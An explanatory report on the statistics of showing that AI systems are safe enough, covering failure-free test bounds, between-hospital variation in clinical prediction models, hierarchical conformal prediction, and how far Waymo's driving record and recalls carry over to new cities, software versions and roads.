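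The approach looks much more practical for modest claims. Suppose a hospital tool may fail at most once in 1,000 uses, and its developer aimed for once in 10,000. With 90% confidence before testing that the tool meets the developer's goal, the formula requires about 830 failure-free uses instead of 3,000. Showing that an earlier tool met the same goal takes about 30,000 failure-free uses, which a busy hospital could accumulate within a few years.

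### What a failure costs

One failure in a test of fixed length raises the classical 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Failures have a larger effect under conservative Bayesian inference. To support a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, an assessor who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion miles. A conservative assessor with 90% prior confidence in the goal would need 3.88 billion, according to Zhao and colleagues.

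The difference arises because a death changes the worst case. After a clean test, the most pessimistic assumption is that a good car only just meets its goal, but after a death it is that a good car would be almost perfect, since the death would then be very strong evidence that this car isn't a good one. Zhao and colleagues assumed that no car could have fewer than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because of hazards such as burst tyres. The choice of floor makes no difference before a death, but after one, the required distance would fall to about 2.2 billion miles if an assessor could defend a floor of one in 10¹².

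### Tests that pass or fail together

All these calculations treat each use as independent evidence. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images from 1,000 patients, and the tool reads each patient's ten images either all correctly or all incorrectly. The test then contains only 1,000 independent results, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. Consecutive miles on the same empty motorway are also not fully independent.

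*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies assessors who suspect that test results are correlated but aren't sure. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can claim, with 99% Bayesian confidence, a failure rate below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor instead assigns a 0.35% probability to the results being positively correlated, the bound rises to 1 in 10, which is the worst case consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs.

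More failure-free tests can even reduce confidence. The tests may all have been easy, or the program that checks the answers may have counted failures as passes, and either flaw would explain a clean run of any length. A system with a small but real failure rate should eventually fail, so after enough clean tests, flawed testing explains the record better. This is much less of a problem for a system that might have no faults, such as a simple reactor shutdown program, because the absence of faults would also explain a clean run of any length.

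A few failures can help by showing that the results aren't perfectly correlated, since perfectly correlated tests would all pass or all fail. Testers could also address doubts about a failure-free record directly, by varying the cases and checking that their procedure catches failures they have planted.

### What the records leave out

Testers can count only the failures they notice. If they notice half of them, a clean record of n uses supports a bound of 6/n, not 3/n. The number of uses can also be unknown. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American road-safety institute, notes that companies must report crashes of self-driving vehicles but not the miles they drive. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without the miles.

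Some analysts have instead counted disengagements, occasions when a human test driver takes over, because these are much more common than crashes. Zhao and colleagues think the count is a poor guide to safety. A nervous driver may take over when there is no danger, and a dangerous moment may pass unnoticed because nothing happened to be in the way. As the car improves, its driver may pay less attention, so the count could fall partly because the driver is missing problems.

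Recording the number of failures but not their kind does no harm while that number is zero, but Salako and Muhammad show that it can matter after one failure. In one of their scenarios, a safety monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then one mistake, either intervening needlessly or failing to intervene when it should. An assessor who distinguishes the two kinds of mistake needs about 10¹³ more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, around 1,000 times as many as an assessor who treats them as the same.

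In another version, no amount of further testing is enough. If, as far as the assessor knows, a good monitor might never make one of the two kinds of mistake, then in the worst case a single mistake of that kind proves that the monitor isn't good. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence from comparable systems that good monitors sometimes make both kinds. If the records don't show which kind each failure was, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest.

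### Looking for failures where they are likely

Most ordinary test runs are uneventful, so testers can save effort by concentrating on dangerous situations. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this in simulation without distorting the estimated failure rate. The method was tried on a cruise control system that must brake behind another car and on a drone that must stay within a safe range of heights. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains the steps.

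Testers fit a statistical model to early runs to estimate where safe behaviour turns into failure, and use it to choose further runs near that boundary. They then draw many of their runs from the risky region and the rest from ordinary conditions. To correct for testing so many dangerous situations, they weight each run by its probability in ordinary operation divided by its probability in the test.

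Suppose the car ahead brakes hard at a short distance in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary runs, and the system crashes in 1 of every 100 of these risky runs and never in the others. Its overall crash rate is then one in a million, so 10,000 ordinary runs would probably include no crashes. If half of the 10,000 runs are risky ones instead, testers will see about 50 crashes. Risky runs are about 5,000 times as common in this test as in ordinary driving, so each crash gets a weight of 1/5,000. The 50 weighted crashes add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives the correct rate of one in a million.

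In both case studies, Dietrich and colleagues got tighter bounds than ordinary random testing did. But their method is much better at measuring a known danger than at ruling out unknown ones. In the example, only the 5,000 ordinary runs check for failures outside the risky region. Even if all of them are clean, the failure rate there could still be as high as 6 in 10,000, which is 600 times the estimated rate. The estimate of one in a million therefore depends on the testers having looked in the right region.

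Developers are also relying on the simulator's accuracy. If it gives the tyres too much grip, it will underestimate the crash rate, and running it more times won't correct the error. Developers can check a simulator against ordinary driving fairly easily, but real crashes are rare, so they have much less data for checking it in the situations that matter most.

The weights also depend on how often each situation occurs in real use, which testers have to estimate from data. If hard braking at a short distance is ten times as common in another city, the same car with the same simulated crashes has a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 there.

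## Predicting performance at a site not yet tested

When sites differ, the number of sites tested matters more than the number of patients. A developer that tests a tool on ten times as many patients at the same hospitals learns more about how it performs there, but almost nothing about how it will perform at a new one. The calculations for failure-free testing left out this problem because they assumed a single, unchanging pool of cases.

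The AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across large samples from nine hospitals. Ten times as many encounters at those hospitals would hardly have changed the figures, and a tenth hospital still couldn't have known which of the nine it would resemble.

### The random-effects model

Statisticians usually treat the tested sites as a sample from a larger population of sites. In a random-effects model, the true performance at site i is

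θᵢ = μ + uᵢ

where μ is the average over all sites and uᵢ is how far this site departs from it. The departures follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, which measures the between-site variation. Each site's test result also contains sampling error, which shrinks as the site tests more patients. The departure uᵢ doesn't shrink, because it is a real difference.

Someone predicting the next site's performance doesn't know μ exactly and doesn't know the next site's departure from it. The estimate of μ has a standard error, SE, and the departure has variance τ². The two errors are independent, so their variances add up. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a simple 95% prediction interval on this basis:

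average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of sites. It allows for the uncertainty in estimating τ. It is about 3.2 for five sites and falls towards 1.96 as k grows. A confidence interval for the average leaves out τ², so it can be very narrow even when sites differ widely.

If every site tests the same number of patients and has sampling variance s², then SE² = (τ² + s²)/k. Testing more patients per site reduces only s², while testing more sites reduces all of SE². Neither reduces the separate τ² term in the prediction interval. The table shows the half-widths of the intervals for an AUROC when τ is 0.05 and s is 0.02.

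| Sites tested | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for the next site | The same, with unlimited patients at every site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ± 0.067 | ± 0.177 | ± 0.174 |
| 10 | ± 0.039 | ± 0.122 | ± 0.121 |
| 20 | ± 0.025 | ± 0.108 | ± 0.108 |
| 100 | ± 0.011 | ± 0.100 | ± 0.100 |

Even an unlimited number of patients would narrow the prediction interval by at most 0.003. Going from 5 sites to 20 narrows it by about 0.07, but adding more sites after that helps very little, because the interval can't get narrower than ±0.098.

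Epic's model has an average AUROC of 0.65 across nine hospitals, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 between them. The formula gives a prediction interval of 0.48 to 0.83 for a tenth hospital. At the bottom of that range, the model would rank patients slightly worse than chance.

### How much prediction models usually vary

Most models have too few external validations for anyone to estimate τ well. In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated how τ is distributed across 469 models for patients with cardiovascular disease, rather than relying on a separate estimate for each. The models had 1,603 external validations between them, but a median of only two each. The mean τ was 0.055, and most models were fairly close to that.

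With a τ of 0.05, a model that averages an AUROC of 0.7 will range from about 0.6, which Van Leeuwen and colleagues call poor, to 0.8, which they call good. More validations can't narrow this range. With fewer than five validations, the usual methods also grossly underestimate the uncertainty. Van Leeuwen and colleagues got much more accurate intervals by using the distribution from all the models as a Bayesian prior for each one. A developer with two test sites can therefore take a realistic value of τ from other models, if those models are similar enough.

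Suppose a hospital needs an AUROC of at least 0.65, and the developer knows that the average is exactly 0.7. With a τ of 0.05, about 16% of hospitals, or 80 out of 500, will still fall short.

Their figure could overstate the variation for a single commercial product, because published validations differ in definitions and methods as well as patients. But one team tested Epic's model at all nine hospitals and still found a standard deviation of about 0.07. Knowing something specific about the next site can also reduce the uncertainty. If a model reliably performs better at teaching hospitals than at community hospitals, its developer can make a narrower prediction for each type.

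### A COVID-19 model in 24 cohorts

Calibration can vary much more than ranking. De Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, tested eight models on hospital patients from 18 countries. One was the Wang clinical model, the COVID-19 model mentioned earlier, which uses only a patient's age and history of high blood pressure and heart disease to predict death. Some of its 24 cohorts were single hospitals and others were whole countries.

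| Wang clinical model | Average | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for a new cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Observed deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.23 to 1.89 |

If the model predicts 100 deaths at a new hospital, the actual number might be as low as 23 or as high as 189. The average ratio of observed to predicted deaths, 0.65, suggests that the model overestimates risk, but a hospital that scaled down its predictions to match could badly underestimate it.

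Sampling error accounts for little of the uncertainty about a new cohort, even though more than half the patients in the study came from one Mexican dataset and the median cohort for this model had only 283 patients. Between-site variation contributes roughly 95% of the variance behind the range for deaths, as calculated from the published intervals. Even with a perfectly known average, the range would have narrowed only to about 0.23 to 1.82.

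Building a model with data from many hospitals may help with ranking. British researchers developed another of the eight, the 4C Mortality Score, with data from 260 hospitals, and it had the most stable AUROC, with a prediction interval of 0.72 to 0.86. But its interval for observed over expected deaths was 0.21 to 2.39, even wider than the Wang model's, partly because de Jong and colleagues could test it in only six cohorts, which makes t large. All 260 hospitals were also in the United Kingdom, so they are a large sample for predicting how the score will do at another British hospital but closer to a sample of one for predicting how it will do in another country.

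They concluded that even the most promising models need recalibration before hospitals use them routinely.

Some prediction intervals also don't show how much a single product's performance varies between hospitals, which is what a buyer needs to know. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a 2026 review, combines 34 reports and gives an average AUROC of 0.913, with a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. The reports cover different models, so the interval describes what the next study of some sepsis model might find.

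### When the bell curve is wrong

With only a few sites, the formula depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, which applies the formula to prediction models, warns that this assumption always matters for predictions about a new study.

The ten invented hospitals from the start of the report show how badly a prediction for an untested site can fail. Hospitals A to I had between 0.4 and 0.9 harmful misses per 1,000 patients. A developer who knew those nine rates exactly would calculate a 95% prediction interval of 0.24 to 1.03 for the next hospital, but the rate at hospital J was 3.3. If J had a scanner that none of the others used, the developer could not have foreseen the problem from the first nine rates.

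The estimate of τ may also be poor. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* (2026) recommends giving a confidence interval for τ as well, because the prediction interval doesn't show how uncertain τ is. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) urges caution even with methods that achieve the right coverage on average. A method can average 95% coverage over many sets of studies by producing some intervals that are far too wide and others that are far too narrow, and a developer with one set of test sites can't tell whether its own interval is too wide or too narrow.

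### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. It doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve. Its main assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the cases wouldn't change their joint probability.

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. The developer tries the finished model on 99 new patients, called calibration cases, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th smallest error is four days, the predicted range for the next patient is the model's answer plus or minus four days. If all 100 patients are exchangeable, the next patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This guarantee holds even if the model is bad,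 although a bad model will produce very wide ranges.

Equivalently, the developer can give each of the 99 errors a weight of 1/100 and put the remaining 1/100 at infinity. The weight at infinity stands for the new patient's error, which is still unknown and could be arbitrarily large. The developer then adds up the weights, starting from the smallest error, until they reach 95%.

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) points out that exchangeability fails when groups of cases come from different distributions. Patients from one hospital tend to resemble one another, so 10,000 patients from ten hospitals are not exchangeable with a patient from an eleventh. One of the paper's solutions is to pick one patient at random from each hospital and use only those. That restores exchangeability if the hospitals are exchangeable, but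 it leaves only ten of the 10,000 patients.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) presents a method called hierarchical conformal prediction, which keeps all the patients. Each of K calibration sites gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its patients, so a hospital with 10,000 patients counts for no more than one with 100. The remaining 1/(K + 1) is placed at infinity to represent the unseen site. K excludes sites that supplied the model's training data.

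### Why 95% coverage takes 19 sites

Let α be the share of cases in which the developer will accept a wrong set, so α is 0.05 for 95% coverage. If the weight at infinity is greater than α, the finite errors can never add up to the required coverage. The method then returns an infinite range, which is always correct and tells a doctor nothing. To avoid this, the developer needs

1/(K + 1) ≤ α, or K ≥ 1/α − 1

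Coverage of 95% therefore requires at least 19 calibration sites, 99% requires at least 99, and 99.9% requires at least 999. The last figure is more than the 731 hospitals that were using Epic's second sepsis model in August 2025. These minimums don't depend on the number of patients.

Reaching the minimum number of sites doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. With exactly 19 sites, the finite errors carry exactly 95% of the weight, so the threshold is the largest error at any site. If each site tested 1,000 patients, the threshold is the largest of 19,000 errors, and testing more patients at those sites could raise it but not lower it. With 99 sites, the threshold drops to roughly the 96th percentile of the errors, with each site weighted equally.

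Dropping the weight at infinity makes the ranges narrower but can break the guarantee. In one of Lee, Barber and Willett's simulations, with ten calibration groups and a target of 80%, their method covered 86% of new cases. A method from Dunn and colleagues that averages the groups without the extra weight covered 77%. With 50 groups, the methods covered 81% and 80%, so the difference matters mainly when there are few sites.

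So many sites are needed mostly because a few sites can show little without further assumptions. If 19 of 20 exchangeable hospitals are tested, the untested one has a 1 in 20 chance of being the worst, however thoroughly the others are tested. A random-effects model gives finite answers with fewer sites only because it assumes that performance across sites follows a bell curve, which implies how bad the worst sites are likely to be.

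The 5% chance is also an average over the different sets of 19 sites the developer could have tested. If one hospital in ten were like J, a random sample of 19 would miss all of them about 14% of the time. A developer who wants 95% frequentist confidence that no more than 5% of hospitals exceed a limit can use the earlier formula for failure-free tests, counting hospitals instead of uses. The developer would have to test 59 randomly chosen hospitals and find all of them within the limit. For the same confidence that no more than 1% exceed it, the developer would need 299.

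### What the guarantee promises a hospital

Conformal prediction's guarantee is an average over sites and patients. Coverage of 95% could mean that the prediction sets contain the correct answer for 95% of patients at every hospital, or that they always do at 19 hospitals out of 20 and never do at the other. A company that sells to all 20 has met its target in both cases, but the second would be a disaster for the hospital where the sets are always wrong.

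It also requires the new hospital to be exchangeable with the calibration hospitals, which may not hold when the calibration hospitals are early adopters. Hospitals that volunteer to try a new tool are likely to be large and to have researchers and good computer systems. If a hospital's size, patients and staffing predict whether it joined early or late, the early hospitals probably don't represent the late ones well.

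Van Calster and colleagues report that every model in their study of ovarian tumours ranked patients better at specialist cancer centres (AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95) than at other centres (0.85 to 0.93). A developer who had tested only at cancer centres would have overestimated how well the models worked elsewhere. Epic's second sepsis model had the opposite pattern and did worse at the health systems represented only by large referral hospitals. So a developer can't assume in advance whether a tool's results at early adopters will be better or worse than its results elsewhere.

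Suppose the first 19 hospitals are all teaching hospitals and the next 481 are community hospitals. The calculation then supports a claim about a twentieth teaching hospital, but not about the community hospitals. If the developer wants a separate 95% guarantee for each type, it needs 19 calibration sites of each type, and more if it also divides the hospitals by scanner or country.

A better approach would be to choose the test sites at random from the full list of hospitals that intend to use the tool. Random selection makes the sites on the list exchangeable by design, however much they differ. But some hospitals will refuse, so the tested sites may still differ systematically from the rest. The sample also does not represent hospitals that join the list later or change after the test.

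### Errors that cancel out

Studies often pool patients from many hospitals and report one coverage figure, which can hide errors at each hospital. Suppose the target is 90%, and method X covers 80% of patients at one hospital and 100% at another of the same size, while method Y covers 88% at both. In the pooled figures, X matches the target exactly and Y falls two points short, even though X is off by ten points at each hospital and Y by only two.

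You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, found this kind of cancellation in data on 106,488 patients from 82 hospitals with intensive care units. They used three models to predict whether patients would die in hospital, and tested a method that calibrates separately for patients with and without a particular measurement on record. They measured how far coverage fell from 90% in the worse of these two groups. With patients pooled across hospitals, the method reduced this gap by 1.9, 1.2 and 0.3 percentage points for the three models. When they calculated the gap within each hospital and averaged the results, the method reduced it by only 0.5 and 0.04 points for the first two models, and widened it by 0.2 points for the third.

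For the first two models, most of the lost improvement came from errors in opposite directions that had cancelled out in the pooled data. The third model's result reversed because pooling gives more weight to hospitals where a group is common, so a method can look better by doing well at those hospitals. Neither the reversal nor that model's pooled improvement was statistically significant, so the reversal is weak evidence that the method harms anyone. There is stronger evidence that a pooled gain can mostly disappear within hospitals.

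Pooling can also hide which patients the sets get wrong. For one model, the sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, very close to the target, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the sets could be wrong about most deaths and still come close to 90% overall. When You and colleagues calibrated by both predicted risk and outcome, coverage of deaths rose to 90.8%, but the sets for 63.7% of patients included both survival and death. A safety claim would need a limit on missed deaths, and even a method that met it might give doctors little useful information.

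### Adding a few local cases

A few cases from the new site can replace data from many other sites. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the hierarchical method to a site that already has a few cases with known outcomes. The extended method uses half of these cases to adjust the model's predictions to the site and the other half to help set the threshold.

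The method estimates how much of the new site is still unseen by treating the number of cases at another site, chosen at random, as the new site's eventual total. If that total is 21 and the new site already has 20 cases, only one is missing, so only a small part of the site's weight has to be placed at infinity.

In a simulation with ten calibration groups and a target of 95%, the original method always gave infinite ranges, because 1/11 is more than 0.05. The new method's ranges were infinite with 10 local cases, finite with 15, and about a quarter narrower with 20 than with 15. Ordinary conformal prediction using only the local cases gave infinite ranges with 10 and 15 cases and finite ranges with 20.

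The team also predicted the incomes of recent immigrants working full-time in different parts of California, aiming for ranges that would contain the true income 90% of the time. The original method's ranges averaged about $531,000 wide, which is useless for predicting most people's income. With 20 local cases, the ranges shrank by 67%, to about $175,000, and still contained the true income 94% of the time. These ranges are still very wide, and the team didn't test the method on hospitals.

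The guarantee assumes that the number of cases a site supplies is unrelated to how its cases differ from those elsewhere. This could easily be false among early adopters, since a large referral hospital supplies more cases and also has sicker patients. Mallick and colleagues found in simulations that moderate violations need not matter much, but the guarantee no longer applies once the assumption fails. Twenty local cases also provide very little evidence about rare harms. Even if the tool causes no harm in any of them, the 95% frequentist upper bound on its failure rate at that hospital is about 14%.

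## Whether evidence from one city counts in another: self-driving vehicles

The maker of a self-driving car usually has data from many millions of miles of driving, but in only a few cities. Waymo publishes crash comparisons for five cities, fewer than the 19 sites that conformal prediction requires for 95% coverage. An assessor who uses miles driven in one city as evidence about another therefore has to judge how the two cities compare.

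Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. The assessor states two beliefs as probabilities. θ is the probability that the car meets its developer's goal in city A, and φ (phi) is the probability that its death rate in city B is no higher than in A. As in the single-city example, the limit is the human death rate, the goal is one-hundredth of that rate, and θ is 0.9.

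### The worst case for two cities

The prior distribution that leaves the assessor least confident about B allows only three possibilities.

| Possibility | Prior probability | If φ = 0.99 | If φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car just meets its goal in both cities | θ + φ − 1 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| It is just over the limit in both | 1 − θ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| It is almost perfect in A but just over the limit in B | 1 − φ | 0.01 | 0.20 |

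The car is safe enough in B only in the first row. The third row is the problem, because there the car is almost perfect in A but not safe enough in B. Such a car would have a clean record in A, so no amount of driving in A can count against that possibility.

Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in A without a death, which was enough for 95% confidence about A. The chance of such a record is about 99% in the first row, 47% in the second and 100% in the third. If φ is 0.99, Bayes' theorem gives a confidence about B of

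(0.89 × 0.99) / (0.89 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.47 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.94

This is just under 95%, and the car needs about 19 million more miles in B without a death to reach 95%. If φ is 1, the third row disappears, every mile in A counts as a mile in B, and the car needs no more testing. If φ is 0.8, the confidence is only 74%, and the car needs about 170 million miles in B.

With φ at 0.8, more driving in A wouldn't raise confidence enough. Even if it ruled out the second row completely, confidence would be only 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20), or 78%. For miles in A alone to be enough, the assessor would have to start out about 96% sure that B is no more dangerous, which is hard to justify for a city where the car has never driven.

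An extremely long clean record in A can reduce confidence about B, because such a record is more likely from an almost perfect car than from one that merely meets its goal. With φ at 0.99, the formula requires no miles in B once the car has driven about 93 million miles in A, but it requires some again once the car has driven about 14 billion miles there.

### Why the second city can need more miles than the first

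The result for φ = 0.8 looks absurd. The car needed 69 million miles in city A but needs about 170 million in city B, even though it already has a clean record in A and the assessor thinks B is probably no more dangerous. The assessor might do better to ignore the evidence from A and test the car in B from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues reply that throwing away knowledge may be unwise, and that the two assessments start from different beliefs. In city A, the assessor was 90% confident that the car met its goal. In city B, the assessor believes only that B is probably no worse than A, which in the worst case implies 70% confidence that the car meets its goal there.

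An assessor who started from 70% confidence and had no evidence from city A would need about 194 million miles in city B. The 69 million miles in A therefore replace only about 20 million miles in B. An assessor who can justify 90% confidence about B directly, for example because a verified guard works the same way in both cities, needs only 69 million miles in B and no evidence from A.

### A change of season

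A later framework, from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), lets the assessor state a separate belief about the new setting. They object that current practice tends to either count old evidence in full or discard it. Their example is a car that stays in one city as winter turns to summer. The goal is one failure in 10,000 driving scenarios, and the limit is one in 1,000. They assume 80% confidence that the car meets the goal in each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter.

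In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raises the confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and more winter driving would add little. These figures are a rough illustration, because with no winter evidence the method should give the same answer as the single-setting formula, which is about 83%, not 84.4%.

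The 90% is supposed to come from data about driving conditions. Difficult scenarios, such as rain, poor visibility and heavy traffic, make up 14% of winter driving in the example and 9% of summer driving. These figures support the belief that summer is safer, but somebody still has to decide that they justify 90% rather than 70%. The comparison also covers only the difficulties the assessor has listed. If more children play in the street in summer, and nobody has listed that, summer could be more dangerous despite the better weather.

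### Predicting crash rates for cities not yet served

Insurers have to set a price before a self-driving car drives its first mile in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, presents a model for doing this, using data on 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas from June 2025 to April 2026. The model compares cities by their road networks, pedestrian numbers and human drivers' crash records, and gives more weight to experience from similar cities.

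| New city | Most similar served city | Predicted crashes per million miles (median) | 95% Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.94 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.28 |
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.35 |

The top of the range is about 19 times the bottom for Denver and about 250 times for Miami. Jang had already assumed that cities don't differ enormously, because a more usual assumption gave ranges spanning several orders of magnitude.

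Even these ranges may be too optimistic. In the four areas Waymo already serves, the crash rates per million miles were 2.9 in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. Three of the four are above the top of Denver's range, including Austin, the city Denver most resembles. The software probably explains the difference. The model estimates a separate effect for each software version, and the most widely used version has about six times the baseline crash rate, but the predictions for new cities appear to leave this effect out. Including it would raise Denver's median to about 6 crashes per million miles, in line with the areas already served.

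Jang also tested whether the similarity measure helps by predicting each area's crashes from the other three. Allowing crash rates to differ between areas worked far better than assuming one rate for all of them, but the similarity measure did no better than treating the areas as unrelated draws from the same population. In simulations where similar cities had similar crash rates, about twelve cities were needed for an 80% chance of detecting the measure's advantage over a simpler measure of similarity. As with hospitals, adding miles in the same four places would not have been enough.

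### Waymo's record by city

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its own data compare its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The table covers crashes in which anyone was reported injured, regardless of fault.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
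|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's rate varies much less from place to place than the human rate. The prediction-interval formula from the previous section gives a range of about 0.2 to 1.2 injury crashes per million miles for a sixth city, well below the lowest human rate in the table. This is fairly strong evidence that Waymo's advantage carries over to similar cities. It is weaker evidence about Denver or Boston, because none of the five areas gets much snow, and Waymo chose where to start.

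Waymo has now driven enough miles to settle the question for injuries in general, and for serious injuries when all five areas are combined. It had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises an earlier peer-reviewed analysis that found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries over about 56 million miles.

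Single cities are harder to judge. In Los Angeles, the self-driving vehicles had no serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about ten, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. They also had none in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so they would have had none about 15% of the time.

No city's data yet show whether self-driving vehicles have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference. Even if there had been no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate that RAND used.

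An independent study ranks the cities differently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 for IIHS, the road-safety institute. Companies have to report even trivial bumps, so the team read each crash description and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin.

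The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so we can learn almost nothing about the city from it. San Francisco is Waymo's best city in the company's own data and its worst large city in the IIHS study. One comparison covers injuries and the other covers all crashes serious enough to report. The human benchmarks differ even more. Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's data and 1.27 in the IIHS study. Waymo adjusts for injury crashes that people don't report and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars mostly drive, while the IIHS study uses police reports from the whole urban area.

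Both choices are defensible, and Waymo does better than human drivers with either. But a claim that a car is 90% safer than human drivers in a given city depends heavily on which drivers it is compared with. A claim about the car's own crash rate is easier to apply to another city.

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies, which publish little or no mileage.

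### School buses

In most American states, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. Media reports prompted the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to open an investigation in October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

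NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software classified it as blocking the bus. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September.

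Zhao and colleagues also apply their two-city formula to software updates, with the old version as A and the new version as B. Before the August release, an assessor could reasonably have been very confident that the new version was no worse than its predecessor. It was worse in this one respect, and the millions of miles driven on earlier versions did not reveal the problem. Crash statistics did not reveal it either, because no car hit anyone while passing a bus.

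The same software ran in other cities, so the fault wasn't local. Cities differed in how often the cars met stopped school buses and whether anyone was watching for violations. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded them. A city without such cameras could have had the same problem but fewer violations on record.

Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. It refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall.

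One of the later cases, in Austin on 12 January, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, reports that the car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether there was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it. The software fix could not have prevented the assistant's mistake, and a test of the car without its remote staff would not have revealed it.

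In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

### Freeways

A new type of road can raise the same problem as a new city. Waymo's published comparisons leave out freeways because it has driven few miles on them, so the 271.3 million miles are poor evidence of how its cars behave there.

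In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Construction zones are hard to test for in advance because they move, so a freeway that was open during testing may be closed a week later.

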